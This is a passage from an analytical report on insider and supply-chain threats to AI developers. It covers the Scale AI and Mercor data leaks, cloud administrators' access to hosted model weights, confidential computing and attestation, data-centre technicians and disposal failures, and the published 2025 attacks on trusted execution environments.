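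Scale said it was investigating thoroughly and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. That was the right first step, though it did nothing about copies people had already downloaded. The commercial damage is hard to separate from the effects of other events. Google and Microsoft were reportedly backing away from Scale at the time, but Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in the company, which gave Meta's competitors another reason to leave. OpenAI had been winding down its work with Scale for months.

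The files may have had only modest value to a competitor. Google had renamed Bard as Gemini in early 2024, so the manuals probably described faults in an old model.

### The Mercor breach

The attack on Mercor in March 2026 began with two pieces of third-party software. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and used it to obtain the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The group then published two versions of LiteLLM containing malicious code. They were available for only about 40 minutes, but the library has about 97 million downloads a month, and many systems install updates automatically.

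The Next Web reports that the code searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and software keys, and sent them to the attackers' server. One version ran whenever the machine started any Python program, even one that did not use LiteLLM. The Next Web dates the poisoned versions to 27 March, while the blogger ajing (2026) dates them to 24 March.

This attack did not require any annotator or Mercor employee to do anything wrong, so it belongs in the same category as stolen credentials. Waiting a few days before installing new versions of outside software would probably have stopped it, while vetting or better pay would not have.

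Mercor confirmed the incident in an email to staff on 31 March, describing itself as one of thousands of organisations affected. It said it had acted promptly to contain the problem and brought in outside investigators. Its spokesperson did not confirm whether anyone had accessed customers' or contractors' data, according to Claw Times.

Most details of what was stolen come from the attackers. A group using the name Lapsus$ offered the data for sale and posted samples that included Slack material, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Alger, 2026, *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*). The samples are evidence that the attackers had some data, but they do not establish how much. The table lists the claimed contents, with an estimate of what each part might be worth to another AI developer.

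| Material offered | Claimed size | Likely use to a rival developer |
|---|---|---|
| Interview recordings and identity documents | About 3 terabytes | Little for training a model; a good deal for impersonating workers |
| Source code of Mercor's platform | 939 gigabytes | Uncertain; it might include project tools or scoring code |
| User database | 211 gigabytes | Uncertain; it might link people to projects and clients |

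Security researchers doubt that this was the Lapsus$ that broke into Okta's support contractor in 2022. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told WIRED that "absolutely nothing" connected the posts to the original group, and that TeamPCP was mainly after money. According to WIRED, many criminals now borrow the name. Others suspect that the two groups worked together.

The figure of more than 40,000 people is an allegation from a lawsuit. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that Lisa Gill filed the complaint on 1 April on behalf of herself and others, alleging that Mercor's weak security had exposed contractors and customers to identity theft. The stolen data may include their names and Social Security numbers.

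Other contractors sued within weeks. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* counts at least seven class actions. Some include claims about more than the breach. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, covers a suit which claims that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients, and trained AI models on recorded job interviews. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the suits.

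A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had suspended all its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, and said the incident did not affect its users' data. Anthropic declined to comment. By July, Lazarus (2026) had reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that the stolen material included internal records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta organises reinforcement learning. If true, this is the most serious part of the theft for the developers, but Lazarus does not say how anyone established it.

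Mercor's business has grown despite the breach. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Lazarus that "every frontier lab" had expanded its work with the company since the breach, and that annual revenue, projected from recent sales, had doubled to $2 billion in four months. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, describes talks with investors that would double the company's previous valuation. Later that month, 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, reported that Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor, which is hard to reconcile with Foody's statement about every frontier lab.

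### One vendor, many rivals

Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as newer labs such as Thinking Machines Lab. Companies that build AI models account for 91% of its revenue, according to a financial document obtained by The Information. Scale AI also worked for competing developers, and kept instructions for three of them in the same kind of open document. An attacker who targets a shared vendor can try to learn four developers' secrets in one operation instead of the four it might otherwise take.

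Material from several labs may also be more valuable together than separately. Rubrics show how a lab trains its models, so a thief with rubrics from four labs can compare their methods and see where they agree. If competitors have each spent heavily on experiments and use the same method, that is a good sign that it works.

The vendor may be an easier target than its clients, and it at least has less reason to spend on security. It pays for security out of its own margin, and about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. If a theft mainly harms its clients, the vendor bears only part of the loss, unless its contracts make it liable or customers leave. Meta left, but the other clients seem to have stayed, and Lazarus wonders whether the labs can get expert data on this scale anywhere else.

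Spreading work over many vendors would limit what one breach can expose, but the developer would have more companies to inspect, some too small to employ a security team. Separating clients within each vendor looks more promising. Each client's projects could have their own storage, keys and staff, so that a credential stolen from one project would not give access to others. A developer can go further and have annotators work on systems it controls, so that the vendor holds little data that could be stolen. But the vendor's workers would then need accounts on the developer's systems, which the developer would have to manage.

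### Whether the Mercor leak helped China

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that the leak had made an "incredible amount" of leading training data available to China. In a post quoted by ajing, he valued it in the billions and called it a major national security issue.

In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter argues that Chinese developers would surely try to get Mercor's data. Lapsus$ reportedly asked $1 million for a copy, without promising to sell to only one buyer. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so a buyer might get months of expert work for less than a day's wages. Kannegieter adds that American labs had accused the same developers of training on the outputs of the labs' models without permission.

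The argument depends on the leaked collection containing annotated data or training methods, and Kannegieter acknowledges that nobody outside knows how much of it did. WIRED also found it unclear whether the leak would meaningfully help a competitor. The sellers described about three-quarters of the material as video and identity documents. The rest could still include something valuable, because rubrics are text and take up little space. A few gigabytes in the user database could hold more of them than Mercor has ever produced. But the often-repeated figure of four terabytes is almost useless for judging the leak's value to a developer.

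Chinese developers can also buy much of this openly. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes report summarised by EconoTimes. The estimate is third-hand. Two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors that had worked for Chinese labs, including Mercor. It said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold Alibaba environments for training models in software engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from another vendor, Surge AI, played a major part in improving two Chinese models.

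Mercor acknowledges having Chinese customers, and in December 2026 the heads of competing vendors publicly criticised it for selling to them. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that Foody confirmed the sales, put them at under 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. A few weeks earlier, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* had reported plans for an Asian office that would seek more Chinese clients. Some American politicians want to restrict these sales. Congressman Michael McCaul argued in August that vendors wanting US government contracts should not help companies on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026).

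A theft could still give a Chinese lab the instructions and rubrics that American developers commissioned for themselves, which it cannot buy. The records that Lazarus describes would be of this kind. They would save a competitor some failed experiments, though the benefit would shrink as the American labs changed their methods. A major gain for China is possible but unproven, and Tan's claim goes well beyond the evidence. The published accounts identify no Chinese buyer and no model that improved because of the leak.

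People who gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model that spring reportedly used information from the Mercor breach to find it.

### The workers' side

Pay for annotation varies widely. Surge AI has paid around $30 an hour and the advertisement Katya saw offered $45, which are reasonable rates for a writer, while workers at the end of China's subcontracting chains earn cents per item. Even the better-paid work is insecure. Katya was saving for a deposit on a flat when Mercor paused her project after two days, then cancelled it a few days later. When Meta suspended its work with Mercor, contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours, and Mercor said it was looking for other work for them. Surge faces a lawsuit in California alleging that it failed to pay wages owed and misclassified employees as independent contractors.

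These conditions affect security as well as fairness. Annotators who may lose their jobs at any time have less to fear from breaking the rules, and even a small bribe can exceed a few days' pay. No study cited here measures whether badly treated annotators leak more often, so this is only a reasonable suspicion. Insecure work also encourages people to rent or share accounts, which lets someone who was never approved work under an approved person's name.

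Vendors have responded to the risk of misconduct partly by watching workers closely. Mercor requires monitoring software and also collects information about workers through interviews, background checks and identity documents. This information can put workers at risk if it is stolen. According to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by one of the law firms suing the company, the complaint alleges that Mercor had gathered recorded interviews and facial biometric data in one place. Workers have no practical way to change their faces as they would a stolen password. Criminals could use the recordings and passport scans to pass identity checks in a worker's name, including those of other annotation vendors.

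The breach also allegedly exposed screenshots of workers' computers. If the software took them while people were working, they may show clients' instructions, rubrics and model outputs. In that case, Mercor's monitoring would have created a second copy of the secrets it was meant to protect, possibly one that was less secure. A vendor could avoid much of this exposure by deleting screenshots within days unless it is investigating someone, and by keeping only the result of an identity check instead of the passport scan.

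Scale AI's publicly accessible documents exposed information about its workers as well as its clients. Spreadsheets listed thousands of contractors' private email addresses, some beside labels such as "cheating", and one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Other files recorded pay disputes and named people whom Scale had banned by mistake. Anyone looking for an annotator to bribe could have used these files to find people with grievances and contact them.

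## Cloud administrators and hosted model weights

When a developer runs a model on rented computers, a full copy of the weights has to be on machines that another company owns. Encryption can protect the weights in storage and in transit, but the processors need them in readable form to calculate every word of an answer, so they must be decrypted on the provider's hardware. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are still too immature for large models.

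### Where the weights sit

When a developer adds a machine to meet demand, the new machine fetches the encrypted weights from the cloud provider's storage service over the provider's network, obtains a key, decrypts the weights in its main memory and copies them to accelerators, the chips (often Nvidia GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The developer usually rents a virtual machine, which a program called a hypervisor runs on a physical computer. On ordinary hardware, the hypervisor can read all of the virtual machine's memory.

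The table shows a typical arrangement without special protection. Providers divide these jobs differently.

| Place | State of the weights | Cloud staff who might reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Storage operators, who can copy the file but also need the key |
| Key service | No weights, only the key | Key managers, and anyone who can change the access rules |
| Network | Usually encrypted between machines | Network operators |
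| Main memory | Readable | Staff who run the hypervisor or the host's operating system |
| Accelerator memory | Readable | The same staff, through drivers and debugging tools |

Support engineers do not fit in any one row because they get temporary access to whichever part has failed, sometimes at the customer's request. Other staff may be unable to get into a machine but can use its control plane, the administrative interface for starting, stopping, duplicating and reconfiguring rented machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this can include changing security rules, so an operator who cannot read the weights might be able to give someone else permission to read them.

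The size of model weights protects them less against a cloud administrator than against a thief in the developer's own office. A developer can limit how fast data leaves its rented network, but that limit might not affect an administrator who copies a storage volume to another account at the same provider. Cloud companies also routinely move a few terabytes at a time.

### Keys that the customer holds

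Storage encryption commonly uses two keys. The first encrypts the weights and the second encrypts the first key, so the developer can store the encrypted key beside the encrypted weights. A key management service holds the second key and uses it to decrypt the first for any program that satisfies the developer's access rules. A storage operator who copies the encrypted weights can't read them, but could keep the copy in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the encryption later.

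How much this protects a developer depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

- The provider's own key service, in the developer's account, is the most convenient. The provider's staff run it, however, and could bypass its rules. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt the weights after a simple edit to the rules.
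- A server that the developer controls, on its own premises or at another provider, takes the key away from the cloud's staff. The developer then has to build a secure key service itself and protect the connection to it.
- A key service inside the protected environment where the model runs never releases the key at all. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is difficult to build, partly because some of these environments have no permanent storage for a key.

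Wherever the key is stored, the developer can log each use of it. For its riskiest models, the developer can also keep the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. But once an ordinary virtual machine has decrypted the weights, anyone who can read its memory can copy them without the key. Removing the key service from the cloud provider's control therefore protects the developer from storage operators and key managers, but not from the people who run the hypervisor.

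### Approvals, logs and machines without a login

Support access is hard to restrict because somebody may have to look inside a broken machine. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval let customers approve or refuse a support engineer's request for access, which includes a reason. Approved access later expires. The approver sees the reason but not the commands the engineer will run, and a company whose service is down will probably approve almost any request. Providers also make exceptions for some emergencies and legal demands, and an administrator who misuses a different tool never sends a request.

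Logs are the other common safeguard. Google's Access Transparency, for example, shows customers what Google staff did with their data and why. Such logs should discourage staff from looking at data out of curiosity and help investigators, but an entry appears only after the access, when someone may already have taken a copy of the weights. The customer also depends on the provider to record everything.

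Amazon Web Services says its Nitro System, the hardware and software underlying its rented machines, gives no one a way to log in to a host or read a customer's memory. Operators maintain servers through a limited set of administrative commands, and the system authenticates, authorises and logs each one. None of these commands gives access to customer data, so bribing an operator would not give an attacker a ready-made command for copying weights.

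Customers still have to trust the people who write and approve Nitro's software. AWS also claims that no employee can put code directly onto a host. It hired the security firm NCC Group to examine its claims in late 2022 (Redford 2023, *Public Report*), but NCC Group reviewed the system's architecture, which can reveal a missing safeguard without establishing that every machine in service today matches the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that this kind of restriction is difficult for outsiders to verify, though AWS also includes the promise in its service terms, which should help a customer who has to sue.

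### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department had citizenship requirements for people handling sensitive data, but much of Microsoft's workforce was in India, China and the European Union. Microsoft therefore hired "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, to supervise the work. An engineer abroad would briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the government's system.

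The escorts often lacked the expertise to recognise a harmful command. The think tank FDD (2025) points out that some were outside contractors, so the Pentagon relied on a company's contractors to supervise that company's foreign staff. Requiring a second person is a good control when that person understands the work, but otherwise it mainly attributes somebody else's commands to a cleared employee.

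Microsoft insisted that it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica obtained a security plan the company had submitted and found no mention of operations in China or foreign engineers. FDD describes the filing's account of escorted access as vague. ProPublica reported an opportunity for espionage, not a known theft.

Within days, Microsoft's communications chief, Frank Shaw, announced in a statement carried by Windows Central that China-based engineering teams would no longer provide technical assistance for the department's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, and ordered a review. The rules that followed in September were narrower than his statement. According to ProPublica, they ban vendors from using China-based personnel and require a record of maintenance by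 foreign engineers, which implies that engineers in other countries may still do this work.

Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether staff in other countries would take over or whether it would keep using escorts, but it confirmed a similar arrangement in its cloud for other parts of the government. An AI developer has good reason to ask where its provider's support engineers are and who employs them, since the Pentagon has far more leverage than most customers and still failed to find out for years.

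### Known abuse by administrators

There are few public cases of cloud company staff abusing their access. In 2010 Google confirmed that it had dismissed an engineer for breaking its privacy rules, after reports that he had looked through teenagers' accounts. His job of keeping services running required broad access.

More of the recorded damage comes from administrators who work for the cloud customer. In December 2020, an engineer at the network-equipment company Ubiquiti used his administrator access to its AWS account to copy company data. He cut the retention of some logs to one day, then posed as an outside hacker and demanded almost $2 million. A US court sentenced him to six years in prison. In 2018, a former Cisco engineer deleted 456 of Cisco's virtual machines on AWS about five months after resigning.

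The theft of data on more than 100 million Capital One customers in 2019 is a less clear example. A jury convicted a former AWS engineer, but she got in through the bank's misconfigured firewall, not through privileges left over from her old job. None of these cases involved model weights, but they suggest that a developer should watch its own cloud administrators at least as closely as the provider's, and store the logs where those administrators cannot alter them.

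### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing is meant to stop the hypervisor from reading the weights. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. Intel's version is called TDX, and Nvidia has extended the protection to its GPUs. The provider's staff can start and stop the resulting trusted execution environment, or enclave, but should not be able to read its contents.

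The developer must still make sure that it is sending the key to a real enclave running the right program. It does this through attestation, which works roughly as follows in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic:

1. The developer approves a program for loading and running models, and records its measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The provider's machine starts the program in an enclave, and the hardware measures the software as it loads.
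3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and the public key.
4. The developer's key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the measurement matches the approved program.
5. If both checks succeed, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave. Administrators can relay this message but cannot open it, because the private key never leaves the enclave.
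6. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave.

An Nvidia GPU must also produce its own attestation report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link only after the attestation checks succeed. Users can similarly wait for attestation to succeed before sending prompts, as *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) demonstrated with an Nvidia H100.

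Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that leaks weights, the key service will still give it the key. The developer also has to confirm that the running program matches the source code it inspected. One solution is a reproducible build, in which the developer and the provider each compile the code and check that the results are identical. When the developer replaces a flawed version, it must remove that version's access to the key, or an attacker could start the old program and exploit the flaw.

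An administrator can still copy the encrypted file, shut the machine down, and see when it is busy and how much data it exchanges. Large models also need several GPUs, which exchange data through switches that the provider controls. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that customers on Nvidia's B300 system could not use attestation to check the switches' routing tables or the software that manages them. Customers can check from inside their virtual machine that the connections look healthy, but this is a weaker test.

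Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Yin and Wang, however, write that a firewall blocks access to that memory but the data in it is not encrypted. They measured almost no slowdown in calculations on the GPU, which fits their account. The difference should matter little against a remote administrator if the firewall works, and more against someone with physical access to the hardware.

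Some accelerators have no such features. A developer can attach one to an enclave on the main processor, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight". Their design also covers only the running of finished models. Training outside an enclave produces unencrypted copies of the weights, so the developer must either destroy those copies after encrypting the weights or train inside an enclave as well.

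### What the protection costs

The protection slows Nvidia's Blackwell chips slightly when engineers tune the software for it, but substantially when they do not. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on the same machine with the protection on and off. Yin and Wang made similar comparisons on a different Blackwell model.

| Work | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model, tuned software | One B200 | Under 1% |
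| Running a model, tuned software | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| Running a model, tuned software | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Running a model, standard software or unfavourable work | B200 | 30–40% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Running a model, before most fixes | B300 | 13–27% |

Yin and Wang traced the slowdown to the link between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU itself multiplied matrices at 99.8% of normal speed, but transfers to and from it ran one at a time, and each took about a third of a millisecond to set up. This slows ordinary software, which makes many small transfers and is designed for them to overlap. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in one common kind of work, and a custom loader cut the time to load a model of about 120 billion parameters from 287 seconds to 8.4.

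These results come from companies that sell confidential computing, and many of Yin and Wang's are from single runs. Neither paper tested whether the protection can withstand an attack or measured a model spread over several networked machines, which Asad and Grunseid expect to be harder. The lack of multi-machine measurements is an important gap for the largest models, because a model with two trillion parameters needs 2 terabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, while eight B200s together have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory.

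For models that fit on one machine, an overhead of around 3% is no longer a convincing reason to leave the weights readable. A developer might reasonably hesitate to accept 10% or more for training, where computing can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Who uses it

Apple has one of the largest deployments. Its Private Cloud Compute has handled requests too demanding for a phone since 2024, at first only on Apple's own chips and in its own data centres. In June 2026 the company extended the system to Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* sets out several protections beyond standard confidential computing:

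- No one has privileged access to a running machine, and Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved cryptographically.
- For the most sensitive components, attestation depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so corrupting one supplier is not enough to forge a report.
- A permanent ledger lists every piece of Google hardware in the system.

Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies built open-source software for the host machines, a layer that a cloud provider would normally keep private. Apple phased in the full set of protections over the summer.

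Apple's purpose is to protect users' data, which is separate from protecting weights. OpenAI's Private Inference has the same purpose. Sam Altman announced it on 25 November 2026 as a test with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes prompts and answers that stay encrypted in attested hardware so that, in theory, OpenAI's own engineers cannot read them. Anthropic's approach stores each customer's data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). The Canadian developer Cohere promises that neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

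The same enclaves could protect weights, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) lists weight security as one of two reasons for its research. The white paper describes a design, but *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises it for offering no implementation that others could deploy. The company OPAQUE has proposed a standard that would release weights only to approved hardware, but Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. It is therefore unclear how many leading models, if any, run in a form that cloud administrators cannot read.

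Incidents at smaller companies have already shown how the protection can fail. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) examines two from November 2026. At Phala, where Yin and Wang work, attackers reached a server running in a developers' bypass mode, which left the enclave's protection unused. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code through a component inside the enclave because the company had never set a password for its administrative functions. Volunteer auditors had noticed the missing password in August but had not realised that an outsider could exploit it.

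Customers' prompts were the main concern in both incidents, but if NEAR AI's enclave had held secret weights, code running inside it could probably have read those too. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, which is too little scrutiny for something that would protect a leading developer's weights.

### Several clouds at once

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had arranged to use computers from at least five providers: Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic had agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google, by contrast, runs its models in its own data centres, where many of the administrators are its employees. A provider that sells computing to a developer does not necessarily hold the weights of its newest model, and the developers do not publish a list of where each model runs.

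Every additional cloud that holds the weights adds another group of people to trust. Suppose *n* people at each of *k* providers could copy the weights, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*kn*). If we assume, purely for illustration, 50 people at each provider and a chance of one in 10,000 per person, the annual risk is about 0.5% for one cloud and 2.5% for five. Real providers will differ, and one with poor controls could add more risk than the other four together. Confidential computing helps by reducing *n*, which a developer can influence more easily than the honesty of another company's staff.

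A developer could also keep its most sensitive models off ordinary clouds. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND believes proven technology is enough to build them now. However, it recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. A company that serves a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people would still need ordinary clouds.

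## Technicians and vendors with physical access to data centres

Confidential computing can stop a remote administrator from reading a model's weights, but people still have to install, repair and remove the machines. Some of these workers have no login but could still walk out with a drive. The size of the weights hinders theft over a network but does little to prevent physical theft, since a two-terabyte server drive fits in a jacket pocket.

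### Who goes in

Arrangements differ from site to site, but most large data centres admit the following people.

| People | Usual employer | What they can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Site staff | The landlord or cloud provider | Power, cooling and doors, and sometimes tenants' servers |
| Repair technicians | The cloud provider or a staffing company | Servers, drives and cables |
| Field engineers | The manufacturer of the servers or network equipment | Opened machines, their firmware and diagnostic ports |
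| Cabling and cooling crews | Specialist contractors | Racks, network links and coolant pipes |
| Cleaners | A cleaning company | The outside of the equipment, often at quiet hours |
| Guards | A security company | Keys, visitor records and cameras |
| Disposal firms | Recyclers and hauliers | Retired servers and drives |

A developer that rents cloud computers usually has a contract with only one of these employers, the cloud provider. The others are vendors to the provider or to its landlord. Some landlords also sell a "remote hands" service, in which their own staff restart a tenant's machine or move a cable on request, so the tenant does not have to send anyone.

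Liquid cooling has brought cooling technicians closer to the chips. They used to work mainly on air conditioners at the edge of the room, but in many new AI racks the coolant runs to a plate on each processor.

Repairs are frequent. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78% of them, or about six a day, to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have nearly 40 a day, though a restart fixes some faults without a technician's visit.

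### From fault ticket to shredder

A failed server typically goes through these stages:

1. Monitoring software detects the fault and opens a ticket, which tells a technician where the machine is and which part to suspect. Nothing has left the developer's control yet.
2. The developer or the cloud provider moves the work to another machine and tries to erase the local drives. A failing drive may not respond to the command.
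3. A technician opens the machine and takes out the part. If it is a drive, the data on it is now in somebody else's hands.
4. The part waits in a storeroom, perhaps with hundreds of others. Nobody may miss it until the next stock count.
5. A courier takes it to the manufacturer's repair depot, which may be in another country and belong to a subcontractor. Both the hardware and any data on it are now outside the building.
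6. The depot sends back a repaired part or a replacement. A refurbished replacement may have come out of another customer's machine, and the developer has to trust whatever firmware is on it.
7. The machine returns to service after tests. Years later a disposal firm collects it, destroys or wipes the drives, sells what still has value and issues a certificate.

Most parts returned to manufacturers contain no weights. GPUs and memory modules lose their contents when the power goes off, so a faulty GPU sent back to Nvidia is of little use to a model thief. Drives are the exception, because many operators keep a copy of the weights on each machine's own drives to restart it quickly. A very large model may be spread over several machines, so one drive might hold only a fraction of it.

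Server makers sell contracts that let a customer keep its failed drives instead of returning them. For a modest price, this prevents data from leaving on drives sent back for repair, but the customer then has to store and destroy the drives itself.

### Two failures of disposal

In the best-documented case of failed disposal, the American bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data to retire thousands of hard drives and servers. According to *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022), an announcement by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the movers sold thousands of devices to a third party. Some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' personal information still on them. The bank did not recover the vast majority of the devices.

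NYU's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, quotes the regulator's order as linking the failures to the closure of two data centres in 2016. Staff reconciling records from a separate programme to replace equipment in the bank's branches found 42 servers missing, all of which might have held unencrypted customer data. The branch equipment had built-in encryption, but the bank left it switched off for years.

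The banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in 2020 over the data-centre closures. The SEC fined it another $35 million in 2022 for failures affecting about 15 million customers, and the bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley hit with $35 million SEC fine over data security* (2022), the bank said it had not detected any unauthorised access to clients' information or misuse of it. However, the bank had little means of detecting misuse of data on drives it could not find.

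The bank chose an unsuitable vendor and then did not monitor its work, so nobody had to break in or bribe anyone to get the drives.

A qualified firm can also have a dishonest employee. *ITAD employee admits to stealing and reselling devices* (Staub, 2025) describes a driver for the disposal company Wisetek who pleaded guilty to stealing equipment during jobs in the Washington area in 2023. Some of it was sensitive federal government equipment. Prosecutors said he and others resold what they took and supplied fake paperwork. A customer who accepts a certificate of destruction is therefore trusting the person who had the chance to steal the drive.

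### What physical presence adds

Besides removing drives, someone at the rack can use ports that are not reachable from the internet. Manufacturers include maintenance ports so that engineers can diagnose a machine that no longer starts. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine, watch its screen and update its firmware even when the main system is down. Careful operators put these controllers on a separate network, but a technician in the room may be able to plug into it directly. An attacker who takes control of a controller can keep access even after the server's main software is reinstalled.

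A visitor can also add or swap parts. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* describes a government employee accused of taking processors, memory and hard drives from Homeland Security computers and replacing them with inferior parts. The motive was apparently resale, and the estimated damage was $105,800. Someone who wanted data could swap parts the same way, and an inventory of whole machines would not reveal it.

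Technicians are at a disadvantage compared with cloud administrators because they can't tell from a rack number which model a machine is running. A technician who wanted to steal a particular developer's newest model would need someone else to identify the right server, and the model might have moved by the time the technician reached it. Sabotage requires less knowledge, since loosening a coolant fitting would interrupt any model's training and could easily pass for an accident.

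### The 2025 attacks on protected hardware

In autumn 2025 university researchers published three attacks on confidential computing. All of them require the attacker to attach inexpensive equipment to a server.

| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | Protections defeated | Memory type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 (older) |
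| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX | DDR4 (older) |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security consultant | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 (current) |

SGX protects individual programs, while TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. The Battering RAM figure is from KU Leuven. The upper figure for WireTap is from Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, which puts the cost of the two older attacks at $50 to $1,000. The low prices were a surprise because earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, according to *TEE.fail*, a summary by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) of their own research, which used equipment from second-hand marketplaces.

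TEE.fail matters most to AI developers because it works on current servers and undermines attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted secret keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could then forge attestation reports for machines with no protection. A key-management service that accepted such a report would send the attacker the key to the weights.

The attack also indirectly affects accelerators. Nvidia's scheme depends on the main processor's protection, and Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work unprotected while passing Nvidia's attestation, without needing to read the GPU's memory. Yin and Wang found that this memory is unencrypted. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, explains that encrypting it would slow every calculation too much. The memory is built into the same package as the GPU, so tapping it should be much harder than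 tapping the removable modules on a server's main board.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that TEE.fail requires control of the core of the host's operating system as well as physical access. A lone repair technician would rarely have that control, especially at a provider whose hosts allow no logins. A technician working with an administrator might have it. A provider attacking its own customer would have it, as would a government that could compel a provider to help.

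#### The chipmakers' replies

Neither Intel nor AMD accepted the attacks as flaws they had to fix. Intel (2025) wrote that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It added that an extra protection in some newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published on 28 October. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also said it had no plans for a fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks.

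The companies are right that they had published these limits. But providers sell confidential computing as a way to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine, and under these limits customers still have to trust the operator's guards and technicians. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications had been built on the assumption that customers did not need to trust the operator.

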